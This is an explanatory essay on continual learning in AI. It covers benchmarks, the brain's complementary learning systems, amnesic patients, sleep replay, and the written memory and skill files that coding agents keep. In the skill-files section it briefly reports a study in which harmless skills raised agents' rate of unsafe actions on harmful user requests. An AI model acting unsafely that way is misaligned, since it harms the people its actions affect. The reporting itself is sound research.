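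Continual learning would be much less of a problem without limits on storage and computation, because a company could keep all its data and train a new network whenever it had something to add. Many companies already do roughly this, according to a 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore defines the problem as earning as much reward as possible within a limit on computation.

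Measuring reward instead of accuracy changes what counts as a failure. The paper's running example is a program that predicts the next day's electricity price. Suppose a large power station closes for good and the program forgets how prices behaved before. A test of accuracy on all past data would count this as catastrophic forgetting, but the program would lose no reward.

### The baseline that started from nothing

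Prabhu and colleagues also built a deliberately crude method to see how much these tests were measuring. GDumb, short for Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner, has no mechanism for protecting old knowledge in a network. It fills a fixed-size memory with examples as they arrive. When a new class appears, it makes room by deleting random examples from the largest class, which keeps the classes roughly equal. It trains a network only at test time, from scratch, using just the stored examples.

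GDumb beat most of the specialised methods, often on tests their inventors had chosen. With 1,000 stored images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, it scored 61%, compared with 49% for the best rival. With 500 stored digits from MNIST, it scored 92%, compared with 88%. Its lead on the photographs was larger when the boundaries between tasks were blurred.

GDumb lost some comparisons, including one to a method named BiC, but it beat BiC in a different test on the same photographs. In the first test, a hundred classes of object arrived in batches, and BiC averaged 64% while GDumb averaged 45%. In the second, the network started with fifty classes and learned the rest one at a time. BiC fell to 47%, and GDumb scored 58%. Prabhu and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the number of classes in each batch, although the two tests also allowed different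 amounts of memory.

*Rehearsal revealed* (2021) questions whether GDumb is a continual learner at all, since nothing it learns in one task helps it with the next. That doubt seems right, but it makes the result reflect worse on the benchmarks. If a system that starts from scratch every time can win, winning doesn't show that a system has built on its earlier learning. The method has little future in language models, because a new model trained only on a few thousand saved conversations would barely be able to write.

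### Language models add more settings

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the older research: that learning happens mainly in a training stage before deployment, that the weights hold what the system has learned, and that training changes the weights by gradient descent on a loss. Given the first assumption, much of the classic work did not address learning during deployment. Researchers who work on language models have dropped one or more of these assumptions, and their research now covers at least five settings.

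In continued pretraining, a developer trains an existing model on more text, such as recent news or documents in a new language. There are no labelled tasks, and the goal is for the model to predict the new text well without getting worse at the old. This setting looks fairly tractable. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models of up to ten billion weights learned new text with almost no decline on the old. The researchers raised the learning rate again at the start and mixed in a little of the original text.

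Sequential instruction tuning has gone less well. In this setting, a model trains on one set of worked tasks after another, and researchers test whether this damages its other abilities. On the TRACE benchmark, it weakened models' general abilities, instruction following and safety training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey arranged by stage of training, lists both TRACE and CITB as benchmarks for continual instruction tuning, so even this setting has more than one test.

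Knowledge editing is much narrower. The aim is to change a single fact in a model's weights, such as who runs a company, without changing anything else. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an edit can succeed on that fact and still harm unrelated abilities.

With agent memory, the model's weights don't change. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), for example, studies coding agents that use feedback to rewrite a set of written skills. Such an agent may still fail to find an old note once newer ones rank above it in a search. It may also apply a note to the wrong kind of problem, as when a rule learned from one kind of bug gets into the prompt for another. Many benchmarks for agent memory check whether the agent can recall a fact from its history, but according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, they seldom check whether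 its experience leads it to act better.

In the fifth setting, continual reinforcement learning, agents act in a changing world and their choices affect what they can learn from. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a special case of continual learning. The 2023 paper on electricity prices and computing limits instead treats reinforcement learning as the general problem that includes the rest.

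A high score in one of these settings is weak evidence of how a model will do in the others. A model could learn a year of news perfectly and still repeat a mistake it made yesterday in a customer's code, because nobody had trained it on the correction.

### Several problems, or one that nobody has described well?

The field may have split because continual learning is several problems. It may instead be a single problem that lacks a good description, and a better one might lead to a general solution. The sudden-arrival argument fits the single-problem view better.

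Researchers have tried to write a common description of these settings. *Sequoia* (2021) arranges them in a tree by their assumptions, with the most general at the top. In principle, a method that works in one setting should also work in the more restricted ones below it. The 2023 definition, which includes a reward and a limit on computation, is meant to cover every setting.

However, a common description need not bring a common solution. The three digit tests already have one. If x is the image, c the pair it comes from and y its position within the pair, the network has to learn

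- (x, c) → y in the task-incremental test,
- x → y in the domain-incremental test, and
- x → (c, y) in the class-incremental test.

The same notation describes all three problems, but elastic weight consolidation scores 99% on one and 21% on another. These scores are the best evidence that the problems differ, because the researchers used the same images and changed little besides the question the model had to answer.

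The same experiment also gives the best evidence for a general solution. Replay was the only strategy near the top in all three tests, and its simplest form usually beat the elaborate ones. Mixing in old examples also helps with continued pretraining and tool-using skills. Replay therefore does a lot to reduce forgetting, but much less for the other abilities. It doesn't identify which of an agent's experiences are worth learning from, and it requires training, so it can't be used when the weights are frozen.

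Some people doubt that learning is the important problem, because a system with more context, more computation and good retrieval might behave as if it learned. Hou and colleagues accept that notes and tools already achieve part of this, but point out that people still do much of the improving by hand.

Researchers differ on how many properties a lifelong learner should have, so counting them doesn't settle whether continual learning is one breakthrough or several partial capabilities. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) list ten, where earlier lists had five and seven. They accept that existing methods may fully achieve some of the ten, but they know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed them all. The properties may be hard to combine, or nobody may have run the right test, since each benchmark they reviewed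 covers only some of the properties.

A better test of whether continual learning is one problem would run a single method, with fixed storage and computation, on class-incremental images, continued pretraining, agent memory and a long reinforcement learning task. If the method ranked near the top in every setting, and improving it in one improved it in the others, the field's divisions would look like artifacts of how researchers built their tests. If rankings kept reversing between settings even when every method had the same information, storage and computation, or if gains in one setting regularly made results in another worse, that would support the view that continual learning is several partial capabilities.

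The digit tests vary the information the network is given about the task, but the task is always sorting pictures. Even if one method clearly won, the results would not test the sudden-arrival argument's premise about learning across domains.

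## The brain's several learning systems

People and other mammals learn continually across many domains, so their brains are the best evidence on whether one mechanism is enough for continual learning. At first sight, it isn't. Researchers have known since the 1960s that a person can lose the ability to remember new events and still learn new skills.

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) set out complementary learning systems theory, which explains why a brain might divide learning between two systems. In this theory, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, stores single experiences quickly. The neocortex, the folded outer sheet involved in perception, language and reasoning, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus also replays recent memories to the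 neocortex, for example during sleep, and each replay changes the neocortex's connections slightly. After enough of these changes, the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. This process is called consolidation and can take years in people.

### Why one learning rate isn't enough

In their 2016 update of the theory, *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland give the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole. She needs to learn to avoid the place after one encounter. But if her brain stores the lesson quickly by making large changes to the connections in a single network, those changes may damage what she knows about harmless animals.

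Some simple arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose a network has one weight, w, for the danger at the watering hole, and adjusts it after every visit by

Δw = ε(x − w),

where x is 1 if a lion was there and 0 if not. The learning rate, ε, lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, the weight records only the latest visit, so one quiet afternoon wipes out the lion. With ε = 0.01, it averages over roughly the last hundred visits and gives a decent estimate of the true risk, but a first lion raises it only from 0 to 0.01. A compromise does neither job well. With ε = 0.5, the lion raises the weight to 0.5, and five quiet visits bring it back below 0.02.

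McClelland and colleagues used a rule of this form to argue that any system that learns general patterns from one example at a time needs a small learning rate. A small rate has a further benefit in networks with several layers, where the best change to one weight depends on all the others, so large changes made together tend to undo one another.

The team also showed the problem in a simulation. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, then taught it that penguins are birds that swim and can't fly. The network learned quickly when trained on penguins alone, but it began to classify all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as flightless swimmers. Mixing the penguin facts with the old material made learning much slower but barely disturbed what the network had learned before.

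People suffer much less from this kind of interference. In a classic experiment, volunteers learned word pairs such as "locomotive–dishtowel" and then learned new partners for the same first words, such as "locomotive–banana". After mastering the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. The network that McCloskey and Cohen tested in 1989 lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

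The hippocampus reduces interference by using a different small group of neurons for each experience, which neuroscientists call pattern separation. In its dentate gyrus, an early stage of processing, only about 0.5% to 1% of neurons are active at once. If two unrelated memories each use a random 1% of the neurons, then on average 1% of each memory's neurons also belong to the other. In high-level visual areas of the cortex, where nearer 10% of neurons are active at once, the overlap would be about 10%. Part of a hippocampal pattern can later reactivate the rest, so seeing the watering hole can bring back the memory of the lion.

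But overlap helps a network generalize. When the researchers taught their network only which categories a sparrow belongs to, it also correctly gave the sparrow all the properties that the robin and canary shared, because it represented the three birds in similar ways. It could not have done this with completely separate memories. So the two jobs need different amounts of overlap as well as different learning rates.

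### What patients lost and kept

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed large parts of the hippocampal region from both sides of a young man's brain to treat severe epilepsy. The patient, known to researchers as H.M., had far fewer seizures afterwards, but he could form almost no new memories of events. In *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported that his IQ was 118 but that he scored only 64 on a memory scale where the average is about 100. After six months in a job mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard frames, he could not describe the work or the place, but he still remembered his school years.

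Yet H.M. could learn to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, which reverses the movements a person has to make. According to Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory*, H.M. made seven attempts in each session, on three successive days and again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. His errors fell from session to session, although he never remembered having done the task before.

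Other people with amnesia can also learn motor skills, as H.M. did. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia and 66 healthy people on rotor pursuit, a task that involves keeping a stylus on a moving target. All 28 people with amnesia learned the task normally.

Skill may still depend on knowledge, though people often take these results to show that it doesn't. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time he did the mirror task. His movements improved, but somebody still had to tell him what to do. An AI that could acquire skills but not memories would presumably need the same help each time it did a task.

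Results like these could also mean that remembering events is harder than acquiring a skill and so suffers first from any brain damage. To rule this out, researchers needed patients who could remember events but had trouble acquiring a skill. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, found them among people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

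Researchers asked patients to learn which of two outcomes went with various combinations of cues. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the usual version, in which a player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards and guesses whether there will be rain or sunshine. Two of the cards point to the right answer 75% of the time, and the other two only 57%. Any one trial can therefore mislead, and players improve by picking up the odds over many trials.

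The amnesic patients learned this task normally but remembered little about the training session, while the patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the session but failed to learn the task. A later paper, *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding*, describes the amnesic patients' performance as normal for at least the first 50 trials, so the hippocampus may contribute after that. Even so, a difference in difficulty between learning the task and remembering the session can't explain why the two groups had opposite problems.

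The students in Patel's saxophone class, where each beginner gets only the previous beginner's notes, are in much the same position as the patients with Parkinson's disease. They have a record of the lessons but not the ability that should have come from practice. H.M., by contrast, gained ability through practice but couldn't remember practicing.

Skill learning itself divides further. *Intact mirror-tracing and impaired rotary-pursuit skill learning in patients with Huntington's disease* (Gabrieli, Stebbins and Singh, 1997) reports that people with this disease, another disease of the basal ganglia, learned mirror tracing (following a line seen in a mirror) normally but had trouble learning rotary pursuit (following a moving dot). The paper suggests that the basal ganglia matter for learning a sequence of movements, but not for skills in which a person keeps correcting errors by sight.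 If that is right, "skill acquisition" covers more than one ability, even among skills as similar as these.

Amnesic patients can also acquire some knowledge through repetition. H.M. drew an accurate floor plan of the bungalow he had moved into after his operation and lived in for eight years. UC San Diego described a study in which people with profound memory loss learned to pick the correct objects 95% and 100% of the time, without knowing how they did it. One pointed to his head and said that "somehow or another the hand goes for it".

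### Replay in sleep

If memories move to the cortex, old ones should survive damage to the hippocampus better than new ones. In a 1992 experiment that McClelland and colleagues cite, rats learned to fear a cage where they had been shocked. Those that lost the hippocampus within a day showed no sign of remembering the cage, but those that lost it weeks later remembered it much better. Ordinary forgetting would have weakened the older memories more, so something had made them less dependent on the hippocampus.

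Replay is the likely cause. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the hippocampus of rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored also tended to fire together when it later slept in a different apparatus. They had not done so when it slept before exploring, so the pattern must have come from the experience. According to Kumaran and colleagues, replay runs about 20 times faster than the original events, which lets the brain repeat one event many times in a single sleep. When researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry the replay, rats consolidated their memories significantly less well. This is stronger evidence than the recordings, because it shows that consolidation depends at least partly on those bursts.

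The brain replays some experiences more than others. Replay in rats favours routes through places where they found rewards. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that this gives rare but important events more weight than their frequency would. A child who has met a hundred friendly dogs and one vicious one may replay the bad encounter often enough to change what she believes about dogs. The same process might contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder if one terrible memory is reactivated again and again. Mixing randomly chosen old examples into a model's training gives the important ones no extra weight.

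### Where the division blurs

The theory originally implied that new memories should need the hippocampus for a long time. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found an exception. They trained rats to find food in an arena, where the flavour of a sample, such as banana, indicated the food's location. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places. They then learned two new pairs after a single exposure to each, and still remembered them after the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later. Rats learned new pairs more slowly in an unfamiliar arena.

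McClelland replied in 2013 with a simulation that used the same kind of network as the penguin experiment. The penguin had been a poor test of this case because, unlike the birds the network already knew, it could swim but not fly. This time McClelland compared a new bird that could fly with one that could swim but not fly. The network learned about the flying bird quickly and without damaging its old knowledge, while the other bird again required slow, mixed training. Both were trained with the same small learning rate, but the weights changed more for the flying bird because how fast a layered network learns also depends on what its weights already encode and how well the new fact fits.

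Kumaran and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that the cortex always learns slowly, and now say that its speed depends on prior knowledge. The rats still needed a hippocampus to learn the new pairs initially, so prior knowledge shortens the time the hippocampus is needed but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

This is encouraging for pretrained language models, which have much prior knowledge for new facts to fit. But the new facts have to agree with the old ones, and sharing a pattern among themselves isn't enough. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, such a pattern kept the old facts inaccessible.

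The hippocampus also does more than store separate events. People who watch a stream of shapes for a few minutes often learn which ones tend to appear together. The cortex should be too slow to learn this, and a hippocampus that stored every event separately should miss the pattern. In 2017 Anna Schapiro and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus contains two pathways. One has sparse connections and a high learning rate, and stores separate events. The other bypasses the dentate gyrus, has denser connections and a lower learning rate, and learns regularities within minutes or hours.

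Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, reviewed how well this model has held up. In two studies, amnesic patients scored at or near chance on tests of such regularities. A patient with damage specifically to the dentate gyrus succeeded, as the model predicts. This is good evidence against a strict division between a hippocampus for events and a cortex for patterns, but weaker evidence for the particular pathways, since it rests partly on one patient and the review comes from the laboratory behind the model. The researchers tested the amnesic patients only after they had seen the stream, so the patients may have learned the patterns and then lost them. The 1995 paper also cited experiments in which amnesic patients recognized whether new items followed the rules of an artificial grammar as well as healthy people did.

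*The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* goes further, arguing that there is too little evidence for two memory systems that differ in speed or stability. Even if that is right, it concerns only the hippocampus and the cortex, so the opposite problems of the amnesic and Parkinson's patients would still be evidence for separate learning systems.

### From brains to machines

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that intelligent agents must have two learning systems. Their argument about conflicting demands applies to artificial networks as well as brains, but it doesn't show that a machine needs anything like a hippocampus. Unlike an animal, a machine can be retrained on a perfect record of its past if the company training it has enough computing power. Language models also already have a fast store in their context windows and saved notes. The main thing they lack is transfer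 from that store into their weights, the gap that *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes.

The theory gives the sudden-arrival argument some support, because a single advance could supply the missing connection. But the evidence from patients gives reason to doubt that this would be enough. H.M. learned to trace a star without first storing the lesson as a memory he could recall, so consolidating such memories can't be the only way the brain acquires a skill. A machine that moved its notes into its weights might remember its clients perfectly but edit no better. It might instead gain skill this way, since its records can include every action it took, but the brain evidence gives no particular reason to expect that.

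These patients show that people can lose memory for events and keep motor learning, but not that engineers could build motor learning first and add memory ten years later. Their brains had developed as a whole before surgery or disease removed one part. Supporting the piecemeal view requires evidence about how engineers make progress and when they would achieve each ability.

The brain may have fewer learning methods than learning systems. Kumaran and colleagues attribute perception, language, general knowledge and skilled action to the same kind of slowly learning network. The 1995 paper suggested that its principles may also extend to the basal ganglia and the cerebellum, another region involved in movement. In his work on brain-like AI, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the idea that the whole cortex runs one learning algorithm. If it does, engineers who found that algorithm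 might be able to give AI many abilities at once. Schapiro's two pathways differ mainly in their wiring, inhibition and learning rates, so even such a sharp division may not require two different ways of learning.

This possibility is the best argument from brain research for a single breakthrough, but AI's history is a reason not to expect too much from it. Developers have had a general learning method for years in gradient descent, the usual training procedure. It works for networks that recognize images, write software and control robots, but those networks still forget. A general algorithm can work across domains without determining which experiences to keep, how fast to learn from each one or when to replay it.

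## Written memory and skill files for AI agents

The notes that coding agents carry from one session to the next are a form of external memory, which lets an agent learn without changing its weights. Some people think external memory will make other forms of continual learning unnecessary.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The fix looks right, but every test fails. After forty minutes, the agent works out that the tests need a database that has to be started by hand. It starts the database, the tests pass, and it saves a note: "Before running the billing tests, start the test database." A week later, the company gives the agent a different billing bug in a new session. A search of the saved notes finds this one, and the agent starts the database straight away.

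Something can go wrong at each step. The agent may misidentify why the tests failed. It may leave the word "billing" out of the note, so that agents on other projects start a database they don't need. A later rewrite may garble the command. The search may miss the note because the new request contains "invoices" instead of "billing". Or the agent may read the note and ignore it.

The idea goes back to two systems from 2023. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes how Reflexion stored written feedback from earlier attempts and used it to improve later ones. Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, saved its skills as short, reusable programs. A modern skill file can hold both written feedback and programs. It usually has a name, a description of when to use it, steps and some final checks, and it may include scripts or examples. According to *Trajectory-Guided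 Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a coding agent chooses a skill by its description and only then loads the full instructions.

### Room for 5,000 notes

If a note takes 200 tokens, a context window of one million tokens holds

1,000,000 / 200 = 5,000 notes.

An agent that writes 50 notes a day, at 200 tokens each, fills a one-million-token context window in 100 days and has no room left to work. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes the same 10,000 tokens a day but reserves half the window for the task, so the space for notes runs out after 50 days. The essay predicts that a new model will arrive at about that time and compress the old notes. At 1,000 tokens a day, the same space would last 500 days.

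Keeping only descriptions of notes in the window also saves space. At 20 tokens each, 50,000 descriptions would fit, but the agent would have to judge from about a dozen words whether a note was worth opening. Eventually, an agent has to condense its notes or leave most of them outside the window and fetch a few at a time. What it remembers then depends on how well it condenses notes or chooses which to fetch.

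### Learning from success and failure

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write skills from five recorded attempts at a task, varying how many of the five had succeeded. They then tested the skills on three sets of computer tasks with two agents, one running GPT-5.3-Codex and the other Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills from five successes beat having no skill in all six combinations of agent and task set, by 11 to 29 percentage points. Skills from five failures did worse than no skill in all six, by 2 to 11 points.

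The billing agent's note is more promising than a skill made only from failures, because the agent eventually found something that worked. But the agent also had tests to confirm that it worked. When Jiang and colleagues hid which attempts had succeeded, records that mixed successes and failures became much less useful. In one test with three successes and two failures, Gemini scored 75% using skills written with the outcomes visible, 40% using skills written without them, and 50% with no skill. In many jobs nobody labels each attempt a success or a failure, and even a clear result doesn't show which action caused it.

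### What rewriting does to a memory

Many memory systems have a model merge new lessons into old ones after each task. This saves space and resembles how the brain consolidates many experiences into general knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this merging can also damage the memory. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes, gave it the correct solutions one at a time, and had it update its written lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

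In another experiment, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its memory over 400 steps. These are its scores at the end:

| How the model kept its memory | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrote old lessons as it added new ones | 43.2 |
| Added lessons while seeing the old ones, with no rewriting | 50.0 |
| Added and deleted lessons, with no rewriting | 64.0 |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
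| Kept the original records and wrote no lessons | 76.6 |

When the model rewrote its lessons, it merged those from different kinds of puzzle, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted its rules too closely to the examples it had seen. Each mistake then influenced the next rewrite. In an online shopping test, one faulty lesson led an agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now".

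More capable models had the same trouble. Zhang and colleagues let four of them inspect, edit and delete their own notes as they saw fit. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, a net gain of eight points. GLM 5.2 ended where it had started, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below its starting score.

Stored facts can also become distorted. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories through repeated rewriting and checked whether they still gave the right dates and distinguished plans from events. With one model, Gemma, the share of memories with distorted dates rose from 8% to 70% by the fourth round. Each round had a different set of memories, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise. Whenever Gemma retrieved a false memory, it repeated the misinformation in its answer.

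One problem with keeping the original records is their size. In an example from *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a task takes up 500,000 tokens and produces 1,000 tokens of notes. A million-token context window would hold only two of the full records.

Old records can also mislead an agent when the task changes. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this in a text simulation of household chores. An agent practised putting objects in places, then cleaning an object before putting it away. With full records of its practice, it scored 80.5% on the cleaning task if it had practised only that task, but 71% if it had practised the simpler one first. The old records showed it picking an object up and putting it down without cleaning it. With short written lessons instead, practising the simpler task first raised the score from 65.5% to 72%.

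The old records did most of their harm on tasks the agent couldn't do without memory, where earlier practice lowered its success rate by 26 points. Its success rate rose by about 5 points on tasks it could already do.

These results fit those of Zhang and colleagues. Full records work best when the next task closely resembles the last, while short lessons transfer better to a different one. The lessons in the household test also came from single attempts, so they had not gone through hundreds of rewrites. A sensible system would keep the records on disk, write lessons from them sparingly, and consult the records whenever it revised a lesson.

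### New notes compete with old ones

An agent that fetches notes needs a way to find the right ones. The simplest searches look for words that appear in both the task and the note. Others convert both texts into lists of numbers and look for notes whose numbers are close to the task's. Jiang and colleagues tested the second method on collections that contained the right skill along with unrelated or similar ones. It ranked the right skill first 88% of the time in collections of five and 77% of the time in collections of 100. When the other 99 skills were similar to the right one, the rate fell to 53%.

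Adding notes can therefore make old ones harder to find, even though nothing has erased them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* concludes that external memory relocates the stability–plasticity dilemma without removing it. Hu and colleagues measured the effect with the following two differences:

- **Forward transfer** is the score on task B after practising A and then B, minus the score on B after practising B alone.
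- **Backward transfer** is the score on task A after practising A and then B, minus the score on A after practising A alone.

Their clearest case came from a simple grid world. Task A was a mix of errands, such as picking things up and opening doors, and task B was always to find an object. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. When the agent stored each lesson as a separate note, forward transfer was +15 points, but backward transfer was −10 because practising B had filled the memory with nearly identical advice about searching, which crowded out the more varied lessons from A.

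The 15-point gain on task B took the agent from 32% to 47%, still below the 49% scored by an agent with no memory. When the researchers stored all the lessons from one attempt together, the agent reached 55% on B and lost nothing on A. The trade-off is real, but in this case grouping lessons this way avoided most of it. With two runs per condition, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

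Notes can also contradict each other. Suppose the company moves its billing tests to a new database. The agent should keep using the new database if the move is permanent, but return to the old one if the move was only a fix for the afternoon. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) defines plasticity as adopting a lasting update, and stability as keeping the old rule when an exception is temporary. The agent can't choose between notes by age alone, because always following the newest would make temporary exceptions permanent, and always following the oldest would block lasting updates.

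Limiting which tasks receive a note can improve an agent's performance a great deal. In the code-repair experiments of *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, an agent learned a rule for fixing one family of bugs. When every task received the rule, the agent averaged 0.713 over the whole sequence, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never updated its notes. The rule improved results on its own family but seriously hurt them on others. When only tasks from the same family received the rule, the average was 0.816.

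The researchers had told the system which family each task belonged to, much as the tester names the pair of digits in task-incremental learning. In a longer experiment with several rules, the agent scored 0.848 with these labels, 0.810 when it had to work out the family from the task, and 0.793 when it never updated its notes. Mistakes in identifying the family therefore removed most of the gain. The agent also never improved a rule after saving it, although it returned to a family with a saved rule 17 times. With a second model that was already good at the repairs, memory made no clear difference.

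### Relevant skills that do harm

Finding a relevant note doesn't always help. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attempt software and office tasks with different skills and with none. They confirmed 307 cases in which a run with a skill did worse than another run on the same task. In 125 of these, the agent failed a task that the other run completed. In the remaining 182, it succeeded but used far more time or computation.

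Most of the harmful skills looked relevant. In 86 of the 125 failures, the agent omitted or mishandled a task requirement, such as a calculation or an output format. When an agent succeeded but used excessive resources, the cause was often unnecessary checking. A skill might include an instruction to run every test and fix every failure before stopping, which makes sense before a product launch but not after correcting one label. Dong and colleagues searched specifically for cases of harm, so their count doesn't show how often skills cause it. In an earlier benchmark they cite, skills helped on average but lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks.

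A skill can do harm even when the agent doesn't use it. *The Regression Tax* (2026) found that a skill's description can change an agent's behaviour just by being in the context window. Skills can also override the agent's reading of its input or make it skip checks it would otherwise have made. The best skills in that study did better than the others mainly because they caused fewer new failures.

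Skill files can also affect safety. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested harmless skills written by experts. The skills raised agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks by 8.7 percentage points, but they also raised the rate of unsafe actions by 12.7 points when users made harmful requests. Skill files have an advantage over weight changes because people can read them before installing them. But checking for malicious instructions would not catch this problem, because these skills contain none. A developer would have to repeat its safety tests with the skills installed.

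### Where notes have helped

Notes have helped most in computer work that repeats the same procedures. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, failures caused by a badly prepared computing environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2% when agents had skills, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Mistakes in the underlying algorithm hardly changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. Skills mostly worked by giving the agent a reliable order of steps, and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases.

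This kind of memory suits software projects because they have odd requirements that no model could have learned in training, and the same ones keep coming up. A sentence or a command is often enough to record the solution, and tests show whether it worked. Simulated household chores share some of these features. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, putting past records in the context window raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on the chores from 54% to 90%. On a wider range of tasks in everyday apps, the same approach raised its success rate only from 52% to 59%.

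Overall gains are often modest too. In the runs that Jiang and colleagues compared, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with skills and 59.1% without, averaged over good and bad source material. *REM* (2026), a study of coding agents, says stored experience rarely builds on itself in practice. It argues that better search won't be enough, because a memory's value depends on what the agent is doing when it receives it.

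### Are notes and context enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would provide most of continual learning and that this would be clear within the year. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, came to a similar view that month after using Claude Opus 4.6. The model would look through Ball's earlier projects, find that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step, and allow for it in the new plan. Ball saw this as a kind of learning on the job that required no breakthrough.

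Others had made the case too. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that language models wouldn't learn as people do, but that the results would look the same with enough context and computing power. Daniel Paleka, another researcher, proposed a very simple system with a long context window, one file for all useful feedback, and a separate skill file for any part that grew too long. The economist Samuel Hammond pointed out that the data a model stores while reading already acts rather like a temporary change to its weights. Hammond thought permanent changes might not add much if companies keep releasing better models every few months.

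*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the most detailed case for written memory. It attributes the faults of current memory to models being bad at writing notes, and it suggests training them to do it better. A model would finish a task and write notes for a fresh copy to use on similar and unrelated tasks. Training would reward the model for the copy's results and penalize long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note, which many current agents judge badly. The essay acknowledges that notes don't make a model more intelligent and relies on the next model for that improvement.

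Critics reply that models cope badly with large amounts of new, interrelated material in their context windows. A model can handle a few hundred separate facts about a company, but may struggle with a new branch of science in which every idea depends on many others. In a discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, the post's author argued that more context can't help if the right idea lies far outside anything the model can represent. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen doubts that notes can support learning in which each lesson makes the next one easier, since only a limited number of notes fit in the window. But Lampinen thinks notes might be enough if combined with a method for training their contents into the weights.

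The other main reply is that some skills are hard to write down, as in Patel's saxophone class. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz answered that an AI can hold far more notes than a music student and can also write tools. With enough work, he said, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This is a fair answer for any skill that someone can turn into a program. It is harder to see how a program could choose the best thirty seconds of a two-hour interview unless it contained a model that had already learned to judge interviews.

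The experiments partly support both sides. Notes let a frozen model learn how a particular workplace operates, which may be most of what it lacks for many jobs. They have helped much less with problems that require a better method, such as a new algorithm. None of the experiments used the training that *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes, so current results may understate what notes can do. If that training worked, it could improve an agent's memory in many kinds of work at once, which would provide some of the generality that the sudden-arrival argument depends on. But the agent would still have to collect separate lessons for each kind of work and need a way to tell whether they were right.

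## Networks with a memory that learns while they run

A written note can hold only what someone can put into words. Some researchers have tried a different kind of memory, in which a small part of the network keeps updating its weights as the model reads, even after release, while the rest stays frozen. Google researchers have built a series of models around this idea, and in October 2026 they announced a version that alternates between waking and sleeping. The work began largely as a way to process long texts with less computation, and the evidence is still stronger for that than for learning while in use.

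### The cost of keeping every token

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back over their context. For each token, the model stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which carries the content. When it reads a new token, it computes a query, compares the query with every stored key, and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The thousandth token therefore takes a thousand comparisons, and a text of n tokens takes

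1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2.

A text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Storage grows too, and at the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gave for Llama 3, a million tokens would need 320 gigabytes.

A recurrent network instead has a memory of fixed size, its hidden state, which it updates after each token. Processing the thousandth token takes no more computation than the first, but the network has to compress more and more text into the same space. In *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) found that the predictions of Mamba, a popular recurrent network, stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens of context, while a transformer's kept improving throughout a context of 32,000.

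### A memory that trains on its input

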